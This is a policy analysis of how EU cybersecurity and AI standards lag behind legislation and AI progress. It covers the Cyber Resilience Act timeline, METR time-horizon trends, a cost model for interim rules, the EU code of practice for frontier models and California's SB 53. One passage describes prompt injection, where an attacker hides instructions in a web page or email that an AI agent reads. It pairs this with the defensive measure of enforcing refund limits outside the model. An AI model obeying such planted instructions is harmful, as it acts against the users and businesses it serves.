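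The EU Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024 and covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Stanislavova sets out its main requirements in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must protect the data they store and send. Manufacturers must track the software components in each product and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

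The Commission requested the standards in February 2025, and the three European bodies agreed to write about 41. General standards and those on handling vulnerabilities were due by 30 August 2026, and standards for particular products by 30 October. In July 2026 the Commission published a draft that would have given the bodies two more months, according to *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act. The site's later *Where the CRA stands today* (2026) reports that the Commission never formally adopted the extension. The 30 August deadline therefore stood, and it passed with no standard ready.

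The first standard supporting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It sets out general principles for managing security from design to the end of support. More than thirty others are in progress. The standard on handling vulnerabilities is a draft, and in July the standards bodies expected one of the general parts only in autumn 2027, weeks before the Act's duties start. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reported that ETSI had begun the approval process for its share of the product standards, which cover products including operating systems, routers, toys and wearables. SC Media UK's *EU cyber resilience act standards move forward* gives December 2026 as the expected date for final versions. By November the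 Commission had cited none of the Act's standards in the Official Journal, so following them did not yet give a product a presumption of conformity.

The radio standards took about thirty months from request to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the new standards around August 2027, four months before manufacturers need them. But there were only three radio standards, and the 41 new ones are unlikely to all be ready by then.

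The Act's legal dates are the same as in 2024. On 7 December 2026 Stanislavova still gave 11 December 2027 for full application. The dates have probably held partly because only Parliament and the Council together can change them, whereas the Commission had set the date of the radio rules itself and could change it. This makes postponement harder but still possible, as the AI Act's postponement showed.

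In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the German industry federation BDI proposes to postpone or ease EU digital rules until 36 months after standards are available. If the last general standard for the Cyber Resilience Act came in autumn 2027, the duties that depend on it would start in autumn 2030. Companies need time to redesign products after a standard appears, but three years is long. The plan would also reward slow drafting of standards, as the trigger first proposed for the AI Act would have.

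The Act's reporting duty did not need to wait. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product have had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month. The duty also covers products already on the market. Manufacturers still needed some help with interpretation, and in July the Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

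### Complying when no standard exists

If the Commission has not cited a standard for a product by 11 December 2027, the manufacturer still has to assess the product's security risks and decide how to meet each requirement that applies. It also has to test the product, list its software components, set up a process for fixing flaws and document all this. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. With no standard to point to, it may have to defend its choice of measures to a national authority years later.

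Manufacturers of most products, such as connected lamps or simple games, may assess their own products whether or not they follow a standard. Products in the most sensitive categories, such as firewalls, need an independent assessment even if the manufacturer follows a standard.

The missing standard matters most for a group in between, which the Act calls important products of class I. It includes password managers, routers, smart locks and baby monitors. Makers may assess these products themselves only if they apply harmonised standards, common specifications or a European certification scheme that covers the requirements. Otherwise, they must go to a notified body.

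This could create a queue. If 3,000 such products needed an assessment and Europe's notified bodies could handle 150 a month (both invented figures), the work would take twenty months, and only twelve remain. The EU has tried to avoid this by starting early. Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline, member states could begin designating notified bodies in June 2026 and aim to have enough of them by 11 December 2026. By contrast, late national authorities were part of the official reason for the AI Act's delay.

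Manufacturers can also work from drafts. ETSI's drafts are free to read, and cyberresilienceact.eu advises companies to build to the mature ones because the final texts will probably not differ much. A draft gives no legal protection, but it greatly reduces guesswork. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported in October that the Commission wants to let companies use the standards bodies' interim outputs to support conformity. The Commission also wants to clarify when it may use common specifications. Either change would help in this situation if legislators adopt it in time.

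Even a finished standard will not remove all the uncertainty. The Act requires "state of the art" protection for data but does not specify an encryption method. In late November 2026, according to Stanislavova, the American National Security Agency and eight technology companies urged organisations to move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after AI companies made discoveries that could threaten current systems. A law that listed the accepted methods of 2024 might now need amending. The Act's general wording avoids that problem, but manufacturers must guess what will count as state of the art in 2028.

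### The cost to small firms

Interpreting the law, writing the documentation and paying an assessor cost about the same whether a company sells many devices or few. If this comes to 40,000 euros for a smart lock (an invented figure), a firm that sells 2,000 locks has to recover 20 euros on each, while a firm that sells a million has to recover only 4 cents. A missing standard therefore hurts small firms most. Large companies can also employ specialists to interpret the requirements and can more easily afford a notified body.

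The available industry figures concern a related law, the EU's Machinery Regulation, which has its own security requirements. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission in January to postpone those requirements to December 2027, because the standards were not expected until late 2026 and small manufacturers would be disproportionately burdened. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) estimates the cost of complying first with that regulation and then with the Cyber Resilience Act. The estimate includes 250,000 euros for work such as documentation, software design and double validation, and 300,000 euros for industrialisation, across up to thirty ranges of machines. The paper describes 70 percent of the costs as generic and unavoidable.

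These estimates come from companies that want a delay, and they are for machines much more complex than a smart lock. But the underlying complaint is sound, because paying for the same work twice does not make anyone safer. It supports aligning the two laws' dates and helping small firms with templates or the cost of assessment. It is a weaker argument for postponing a rule for everyone, including the large manufacturers that sell most of the devices and can afford to comply.

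### A car rule that came before its standard

The UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, in June 2020. The matching international standard, ISO/SAE 21434, did not appear until August 2021. The regulation requires a manufacturer to run a security management system covering development, production and the years after sale, and an authority must approve both the system and each vehicle type. An annex lists threats the manufacturer must consider, such as fake messages sent to the vehicle or tampered software updates, along with measures against them.

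The forum could act before the standard was published because the regulation sets out what the manufacturer must achieve and demonstrate, while the standard describes how an engineering department can organise the work. Both sides also had access to the drafts, and the forum's guidance on interpreting the regulation could refer to the draft standard. The EU applied the regulation to new vehicle types from July 2022, so manufacturers had the finished standard for eleven months before the first deadline. If the forum had waited for publication before voting, the duties would probably have started at least a year later.

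In July 2024 the EU extended the requirement to all new vehicles, including older designs. Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU that year because the car did not meet the cybersecurity rules, and Volkswagen dropped some older models. This was expensive for the companies and inconvenient for some buyers, but it left no lasting exemption for old designs like the one the AI Act allows.

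### Whether the devices became safer

The Macan's withdrawal is evidence that a rule changed what companies sell, but not that cars suffer fewer attacks. The effects of the rules on household devices are even harder to judge. The British regulations require a first official review by April 2029, five years after they took effect. The surveys of manufacturers' reporting policies provide a useful baseline, but they cover companies worldwide, many of which may not sell in Britain.

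Few fines in the first years would not necessarily mean that most firms comply, because authorities may not have started to punish those that don't. The UK Government's *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet*, on the EU radio rules that apply in Northern Ireland, describes an initial focus on advice and support while businesses adapt.

Attacks have not stopped. In late 2025 the internet company Cloudflare estimated that a network of hijacked devices called Aisuru controlled between one and four million machines, several times as many as Mirai at its peak. This does not prove that the British or EU rules failed, because many of the devices were older or sold elsewhere, and attackers now often exploit software flaws instead of default passwords. But it suggests that banning shared passwords, though worthwhile, addresses only part of the problem, and that one country's rule does little about attacks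 from devices in other countries.

There can be no evidence of results from the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements until they apply in December 2027. The reporting duty may help before then, because manufacturers must report exploited flaws to the EU's cybersecurity agency as well as to national response teams. If the agency publishes regular totals by type of product, researchers can compare the years before and after the main requirements apply. Reports may well increase at first simply because manufacturers are looking harder for flaws.

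### The British code on AI security

Britain has since repeated the first two steps for AI. In January 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI, with thirteen principles for developers and the organisations that run AI systems. The principles include protecting training data and models from tampering, testing systems before release, and monitoring their behaviour in use. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April and into a European standard, EN 304 223, around the end of the year. The AI code took about twelve months to become a European standard, compared with twenty for the device code.

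Britain has not taken the third step, making some of the principles binding. EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. JTC 21 is writing a separate security standard for that purpose. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that recent research on attacks against AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software) appeared after the drafting cycle, and the working documents did not yet reflect it.

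Some of the device duties would transfer easily to AI. A law could require developers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and a date until which they will fix them. Neither duty needs a new standard. But the most serious weaknesses are harder to cover with a short rule. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads, and nobody has a simple test that shows whether an agent will always ignore such instructions.

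A short rule could instead limit the damage. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing limits on an agent's permissions outside the model that generates its decisions. If a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to 100 euros, for example, the payment system can reject any larger refund, even if the agent has been tricked into requesting it. An inspector could test the limit by requesting a refund of 101 euros.

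## How long AI standards take and how far AI advances meanwhile

The main AI standards whose full history is on record took between three and a little over four years. That is slow, but not unusually so for a standard. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) gives 24 to 36 months as typical for ISO/IEC standards and 18 to 48 months for those of the IEEE, an engineers' association. Unlike car hoods, AI systems change a great deal in that time, which makes the wait harder to justify but also makes a lasting rule harder to write.

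### The record of AI standards

| Standard | Subject | Start | Publication | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | terms and concepts | April 2018 | July 2022 | 51 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | guidance on managing risk | not recorded; draft in January 2022 | February 2023 | 12 from the draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | an organisation's AI management system | August 2020 | December 2023 | 40 |
| EN 18286 | quality management under the AI Act | May 2023 | July 2026, cited in October 2026 | 38, or 41 to the citation |
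| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | guidance on risks in generative AI | not recorded | in development in July 2026 | unfinished |
| ISO/IEC 25590 | output data quality in generative AI | not recorded | in development in July 2026 | unfinished |

The starting dates are not strictly comparable. The count for ISO/IEC 22989 begins with the first meeting of the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, held in Beijing on 18 to 20 April 2018 (DIN slides, 2018). The subcommittee set up its working group on foundational standards that month, according to the Japanese Standards Association (2019). The count for EN 18286 begins with the European Commission's request, made when the AI Act was still a bill. Counted from the Act's final text in July 2024, the time to citation was 27 months.

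ISO/IEC 42001 took about 39 months to develop, with 26 spent producing a draft for public comment and 13 on comments and votes. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, an entry in a British catalogue, dates the start of work to 26 August 2020, the draft to 9 November 2022 and publication to 18 December 2023. For ISO/IEC 23894, AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* gives dates only for the draft and the finished text, and the 12 months between them probably leave out most of the work.

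The wait may continue after a standard is published. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), a sales catalogue, lists a Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in May 2026, more than two years after ISO and the IEC published the text. Becoming a European standard did not make it a harmonised standard, because the Commission had rejected it for the AI Act.

Most of these documents govern how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 22989 only defines terms (ISO, 2022), and ISO/IEC 23894 contains guidance that any organisation can adapt to its own situation (IEC, 2023). ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, but they cover the management of AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications" (ISO, 2023). A company could therefore comply with it and still sell a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten, provided it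 had assessed that risk and decided to accept it.

A measurable limit is hard to write for AI in general. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines the AI Act's duty of robustness, roughly a system's ability to keep performing well when conditions change. The Act gives no metrics or thresholds for it, and the only international text on the subject that Europe had adopted was a general overview of methods for neural networks. The paper illustrates the difficulty with two video systems. A filter that protects children should block too much rather than too little, whereas a shop may accept many false alarms from a system that detects thieves. A single limit on false alarms would suit neither system.

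Even less exists for the most capable general models. By July 2026 the ISO and IEC subcommittee had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité. Besides the two documents on generative AI in the table, the projects include a series on testing and one on what data an AI incident report should contain. Judging by their titles, none of the major projects would limit what a model may do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that existing risk management standards and safety practices are not enough on their own for frontier AI.

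ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society, in May 2025. Nannini and colleagues consider it closer in spirit than ISO/IEC 42001 to the EU's concern with fundamental rights. But they leave comparing the two standards with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models to future research. A government waiting for an international standard on frontier models would have trouble naming a specific one.

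### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks, and records how long each one takes. It then runs a model about six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, rather than how long the model works on it, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

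Half the time is a low standard for anything that matters to safety. In the formula METR (2026) uses, the horizon at a success rate *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*),

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *β* is 1 (invented values), the 80 percent horizon is two hours and the 99 percent horizon about five minutes. METR does not publish the 99 percent figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

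When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. After METR (2026) added more long tasks in January, the trend from 2024 onwards was a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluation on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities are still growing exponentially, with a doubling time of four months. It attributes that figure to METR's original chart, but four months is much closer to the recent trend than to the original seven months.

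These numbers are less precise than they look. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. By January, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the plausible range was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times before the revision.

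The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger specialists, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

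Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between task length and difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Much less improvement was therefore needed to raise the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent growth more impressive than the early growth, and it means that a system with a horizon a thousand times longer is not necessarily a thousand times more capable.

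The most serious doubt is whether the trend holds outside the test. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, so they suit the training methods that have driven recent progress. In METR's November evaluation, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times the one OpenAI observed and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, performance on real work would be about twenty months behind the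 chart. Naam adds that the gap is widening, which would mean that performance on real work is also improving more slowly than the chart predicts.

A second measure is FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI made up of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. In those fourteen months, JTC 21 took EN 18286 from an unfinished draft to a published standard. Tier 4 can no longer measure the speed of progress, however, and mathematics scores are weak evidence of how a model treats job applicants.

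### The growth in 41 months

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. The first AI Act standard took 41 months from request to legal citation.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 41 months | Rise in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original trend) | 5.9 | 58-fold |
| 4 months (reported in November 2026) | 10.3 | 1,200-fold |
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 11.4 | 2,600-fold |

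Small errors in the doubling time change the result greatly. If the true figure is within 10 percent of four months, the rise could be from about 640-fold to 2,700-fold. The starting point matters as much. Over the 27 months from the Act's final text to the citation, a four-month doubling time gives a rise of about 108-fold. These figures are also calculated from the doubling time rather than measured, because METR's tasks stopped giving reliable readings before the period ended. A cautious reader might conclude only that the length of the longest task AI could finish grew at least several dozen-fold while the committee worked.

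None of this measures harm, which depends on how often people use a system, how often it fails and how much damage each failure does. Greater capability can reduce the failure rate. If a better screening tool makes mistakes half as often but three times as many employers use it, the number of wrongly rejected applicants rises by 50 percent. If use stays the same, the number halves. A language model can now do a week's programming, but that does not change a simple scoring program that a bank bought in 2022.

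The link is closer for misuse of general models. An attack on a company's network is a long task with many steps, and a model that can finish longer tasks can do more of it unaided, but defenders have the same tools. The growth figures are therefore a good reason to doubt that a standard designed for the models of 2023 fits those of 2026, but a government can't use them to work out how many people a rule would have protected.

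### A test for waiting

That has to come from an estimate of the harm itself. The first section's model of waiting compared the net harm a rule prevents during the delay with the cost of aligning it later. Once the cost of divergence is included, an interim rule is worth having if

*H* × *T* > *R* + *D*.

Here *H* is the net harm prevented each year, *T* the expected delay in years, *R* the cost of redesigning products when the standard arrives, and *D* the cost of divergence, such as separate tests and documents for one country.

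Suppose a medium-sized country is considering a rule on recruitment software that would prevent a net 20 million euros of harm a year. Later redesign would cost 30 million and divergence 15 million (all these figures are invented). The rule would take 27 months to make up for that 45 million. If the standard takes 41 months, as EN 18286 did, the rule prevents 68 million euros of harm and leaves the country 23 million better off. If the standard takes a year, the rule prevents only 20 million, so the country should wait.

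The standard may also never come. Let *q* be the chance of that, and suppose the government would then regulate anyway after ten years. The expected delay is (1 − *q*) × *T* + *q* × 10. Firms have to redesign only if a standard appears, so the expected cost of redesign falls to (1 − *q*) × *R*.

| Delay if the standard arrives | Chance that none arrives | Expected delay in years | Harm prevented (€ million) | Cost of acting early (€ million) | Better choice |
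|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 1.0 | 20 | 45 | wait, by 25 |
| 1 year | 20% | 2.8 | 56 | 39 | act, by 17 |
| 41 months | 0 | 3.4 | 68 | 45 | act, by 23 |
| 41 months | 20% | 4.7 | 95 | 39 | act, by 56 |

Even when a standard is expected within a year, a 12 percent chance that it will fail to appear is enough to make acting better than waiting. The committee's progress therefore matters a great deal, because a text in its final vote will almost certainly appear, while one that nobody has started, such as an international standard for frontier models, may well not.

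People who argue against waiting tend to forget that laws are slow too. *Position* (2026), a paper on common formats for AI governance, points out that the EU's data protection regulation took six years from proposal to enforcement despite strong political support. Acting early prevents additional harm only between the date the rule takes effect and the date the standard arrives. If the recruitment rule took 18 months to pass, it would be in force for 23 months before the standard arrived and would prevent only 38 million euros of harm in that time, less than its cost. But a government that waits benefits from this only if it writes its law in the meantime. If it starts drafting when the standard appears, its law takes effect 18 months after that, and the gap between acting early and waiting is again 41 months.

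Nobody can put a firm figure on *H* for most uses of AI, so a minister can reach either answer by choosing a convenient number. The test is more useful for finding how much harm a rule must prevent to be justified. In this example, with a 41-month wait and a standard that is certain to arrive, the rule must prevent more than about 13 million euros of harm a year. Officials may find it easier to judge whether the harm is above or below such a figure than to estimate it directly.

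### Why fast change also counts against early rules

The growth figures support waiting as well as acting. If AI in 2026 can finish tasks many times longer than in 2023, a law written in 2023 may address problems that have disappeared and miss the new ones. The tests used to measure AI progress have become outdated in the same way. If a law passed in July 2025 had used FrontierMath Tier 4 to identify exceptional models, it would have stopped distinguishing between the best of them by September 2026. A law based on METR's tasks would have had problems by May of that year.

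Obsolescence changes the result of the test. Suppose the interim rule loses half of its remaining effect every *L* years. The harm it prevents before the standard arrives is then

*H* × (*L* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*L*)).

With *L* at one year, the recruitment rule prevents 26 million euros of harm in 41 months instead of 68 million, and the country should wait. Even a ten-year delay would not justify the rule, because nearly all the benefit comes at the start and the total reaches only 29 million. With *L* at five years, the rule prevents 54 million euros of harm in 41 months and is worth having. The break-even value of *L* is a little over two and a half years.

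Changing rules also take more work to comply with. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, built a machine-readable vocabulary for documenting AI risks while the AI Act was still a bill, and worked through seven versions of the text between April 2021 and July 2024. The Act also lets the Commission amend parts of it, such as the list of high-risk uses, to keep up with the technology. Golpayegani and colleagues observe that this keeps the law more current but leaves firms less certain what information they have to keep.

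Standards become outdated too, just as early rules do. ISO reviews its published standards every five years unless a committee acts sooner, and the subcommittee on AI has two amendments under way to ISO/IEC 22989, which defines basic AI terms, according to *ISO/IEC 22989:2022*, a Serbian catalogue entry from ISS. If definitions of basic terms need amending within a few years, test methods will probably need it sooner. Waiting therefore doesn't avoid the problem, and the advantage lies with whichever text can be revised faster. A regulator with the power to update a technical annex can do that in months, but a parliament that has to pass a new act may be no faster than a standards committee.

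### Which duties last

The value of *L* depends mostly on what the rule requires. Numerical thresholds become outdated fastest when they depend on capability. Suppose a law had required approval for any model that could finish an eight-hour task, when the best models could finish a one-hour task. If the length of task they could finish doubled every four months, the best models would reach that threshold within a year, and the rule would soon cover ordinary models it was not meant for.

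Fixed thresholds for computing power become outdated in two ways. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls 35-fold over 41 months, so a developer could match an earlier model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 3 × 10²³, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more and more models exceed the threshold. The Commission may adjust it, but this helps only if it does so regularly.

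Numbers in rules remain useful as AI advances if they describe the protection people should get rather than the technology. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour limit for an early warning does not depend on how capable the product is, and neither does a limit on how many applicants a recruitment tool may wrongly reject.

Duties to report, assess and document go out of date more slowly, though at different rates. A duty to report that an AI system has injured someone applies to any model, but incidents are hard to define. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unsolved how to define serious incidents consistently and tie reports to corrective action without overwhelming regulators or discouraging companies from reporting. The wording of a duty to assess risks can stay the same, but a good assessment in 2023 would not have covered an AI agent that reads hostile instructions on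 a web page. Documents go out of date even if the duty to keep them doesn't change, because, as Golpayegani and colleagues point out, they have to reflect every relevant change to the system.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best example of a text that has lasted. Its draft came out three weeks before ChatGPT, and Europe still adopted the standard in 2026. But it may have lasted because few of its requirements depend on the technology. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, says that a standard's specific requirements either change as fast as the technology or stay abstract, with phrases such as "best practices" that give users and auditors little guidance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that rigid standards turn audits into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a lenient auditor. It favours general goals, with a separate body to accredit auditors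 and punish bad ones.

A law that requires companies to file annual reports will never look out of date, but it sets no safety limit and offers little protection if nobody reads the reports. Reporting duties are still the better choice for an interim rule, because they are easy to realign and give the regulator information it would otherwise lack.

One way to keep standards current is to separate the parts that go out of date quickly from the rest. Bisconti and Galisai recommend separate profiles for each field, which would let a threshold change while the general standard stayed the same. They would define a reproducible test as one whose measured result stays stable under controlled changes, and have laboratories report how much that result varies. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm, which a regulator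 could require today.

Tamponi and colleagues propose a repository of tests and benchmarks open to additions, so that the standard itself can stay short and stable. Providers could suggest new methods and share what they have learned, which would keep the tests current. However, someone independent would have to vet the suggested tests, since providers have an incentive to propose ones their own products pass.

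### Attempts to speed up the committees

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to shorten the first stage of developing a standard. Under its Zero Drafts project, which began in 2025, NIST collects suggestions from the public, writes as complete a draft as it can and hands it to a standards body, which then follows its usual procedure. The first topics include how to document datasets and models and how to test AI systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* presents the project as a response to urgent demand from industry for faster standards.

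If such a draft had halved the 26 months that ISO/IEC 42001 spent before public comment, the standard would have taken 27 months instead of 40. But a draft does not settle disagreements about what the standard should require, which took up much of the European committee's time. Starting from a draft also gives its author a good deal of influence, and in this case the author is a government agency of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

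Another approach is to let people use a format first and standardise it later. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* cites SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, which matured at the Linux Foundation before it became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. Faveri and colleagues point to the internet's protocols, which grew through open trial and revision and overtook OSI, a more formal rival. They recommend interim documents such as technical reports, and a fast track for standards on AI agents. They warn that if the committees cannot work faster, the practices of large platforms will become the standard by default. They also say that a quick standard needs testing and visible use by regulators before anyone will trust it.

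*Position* gives a timetable for this approach. Large public buyers would begin to demand risk disclosures in a machine-readable format within one to two years, the main cloud companies would settle on one format after about three, and ISO and the IEC might ratify it after four to five. The last step is optional, because buyers and auditors could already use the format. If this is right, the timetable depends mainly on purchasing cycles and formal ratification, so better drafting tools, including AI, would shorten it only slightly. The approach works for a disclosure format because firms gain from using the same one, but it is less likely to work for a safety limit, which each firm would prefer its competitors to adopt first.

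If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a committee would have to finish a standard in about 13 months to keep the increase below tenfold. ETSI finished its AI security standard within that time by starting from Britain's completed code of practice. Any government that wants a faster standard can supply a similar text.

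## Laws for the most capable AI models that did not wait for standards

The EU and California both regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, although no international standard specifies how to test these models or how much risk is acceptable. Their laws have each developer write down its own method for managing severe risks and follow it. If a standard appears later, the developer can revise its method without waiting for a new law. New York has passed a similar law.

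### Europe's code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began on 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires every provider to document its model, inform the firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

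The Act doesn't specify how to do any of this, and the only harmonised standard cited so far covers high-risk systems. Articles 53 and 55 therefore let a provider rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that uses another method has to convince the Commission that the method is adequate. Article 56 made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, responsible for getting a code written by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready when the duties began, the Commission could set common rules itself.

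Thirteen independent experts, mostly academics, led the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups commented on three drafts. The work took a little over nine months, from 30 September 2024 to 10 July 2025, compared with 41 months for the first AI Act standard. It finished ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties started. It was probably faster mainly because the experts, unlike a standards committee, could read the comments and decide without anyone's consent. Participants who lost an argument had no vote they could use to reopen it.

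The code was also easier to write because it leaves the hardest choices to the developers. Under its safety chapter, a company first writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The company must consider at least four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

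Suppose a developer fears its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In its framework, the developer would define levels of ability, from repeating a textbook to guiding an amateur through every step, and decide which level it would accept. Before release, it would test the model, normally with outside evaluators, and send the results to the AI Office in a model report. If the model exceeded the acceptable level, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold it.

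The framework must also name who inside the company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The European Commission counts most of the relevant providers as signatories. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Articles 53 and 55, but it can choose another method of meeting them and must defend that method.

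### A weaker effect than a standard

Following the code protects a company less than following a harmonised standard would. In recital 41 of the 2026 law that postponed the high-risk rules, the European Parliament and Council say that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. When a company follows a cited standard, a regulator that doubts its compliance with the law has to overcome that presumption. A company that follows the code has good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office may still conclude that Article 55 required more. That would be awkward for the Office, because the Commission has assessed the code as adequate.

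The same amending law removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. Such approval could have given the code general validity throughout the EU. The legislators reasoned that a text with so little legal effect did not need formal approval. That is fair, but they also removed one way the code might have gained more legal effect.

This limited effect makes the code easy to replace. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, companies that follow it will get the presumption of conformity, and nobody will have to repeal anything. The AI Office also plans to review the code at least every two years. This arrangement would be harder to copy for biometric systems, which need an outside assessment before sale if there is no standard. General-purpose models need no such assessment, so companies could sell them even without a standard.

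### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a framework on its website and follow it. The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and deals with incidents. It covers catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.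 They must review it every year, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Under California's law, a developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). If ISO published a test for frontier models in 2028, Californian developers would have to address it in their next yearly review, without new legislation. But they would only have to describe their approach, so a company that explained why it had rejected the test would probably comply. Brookings summarises the duty as one to "show alignment" with standards, which is stronger than the digest's wording.

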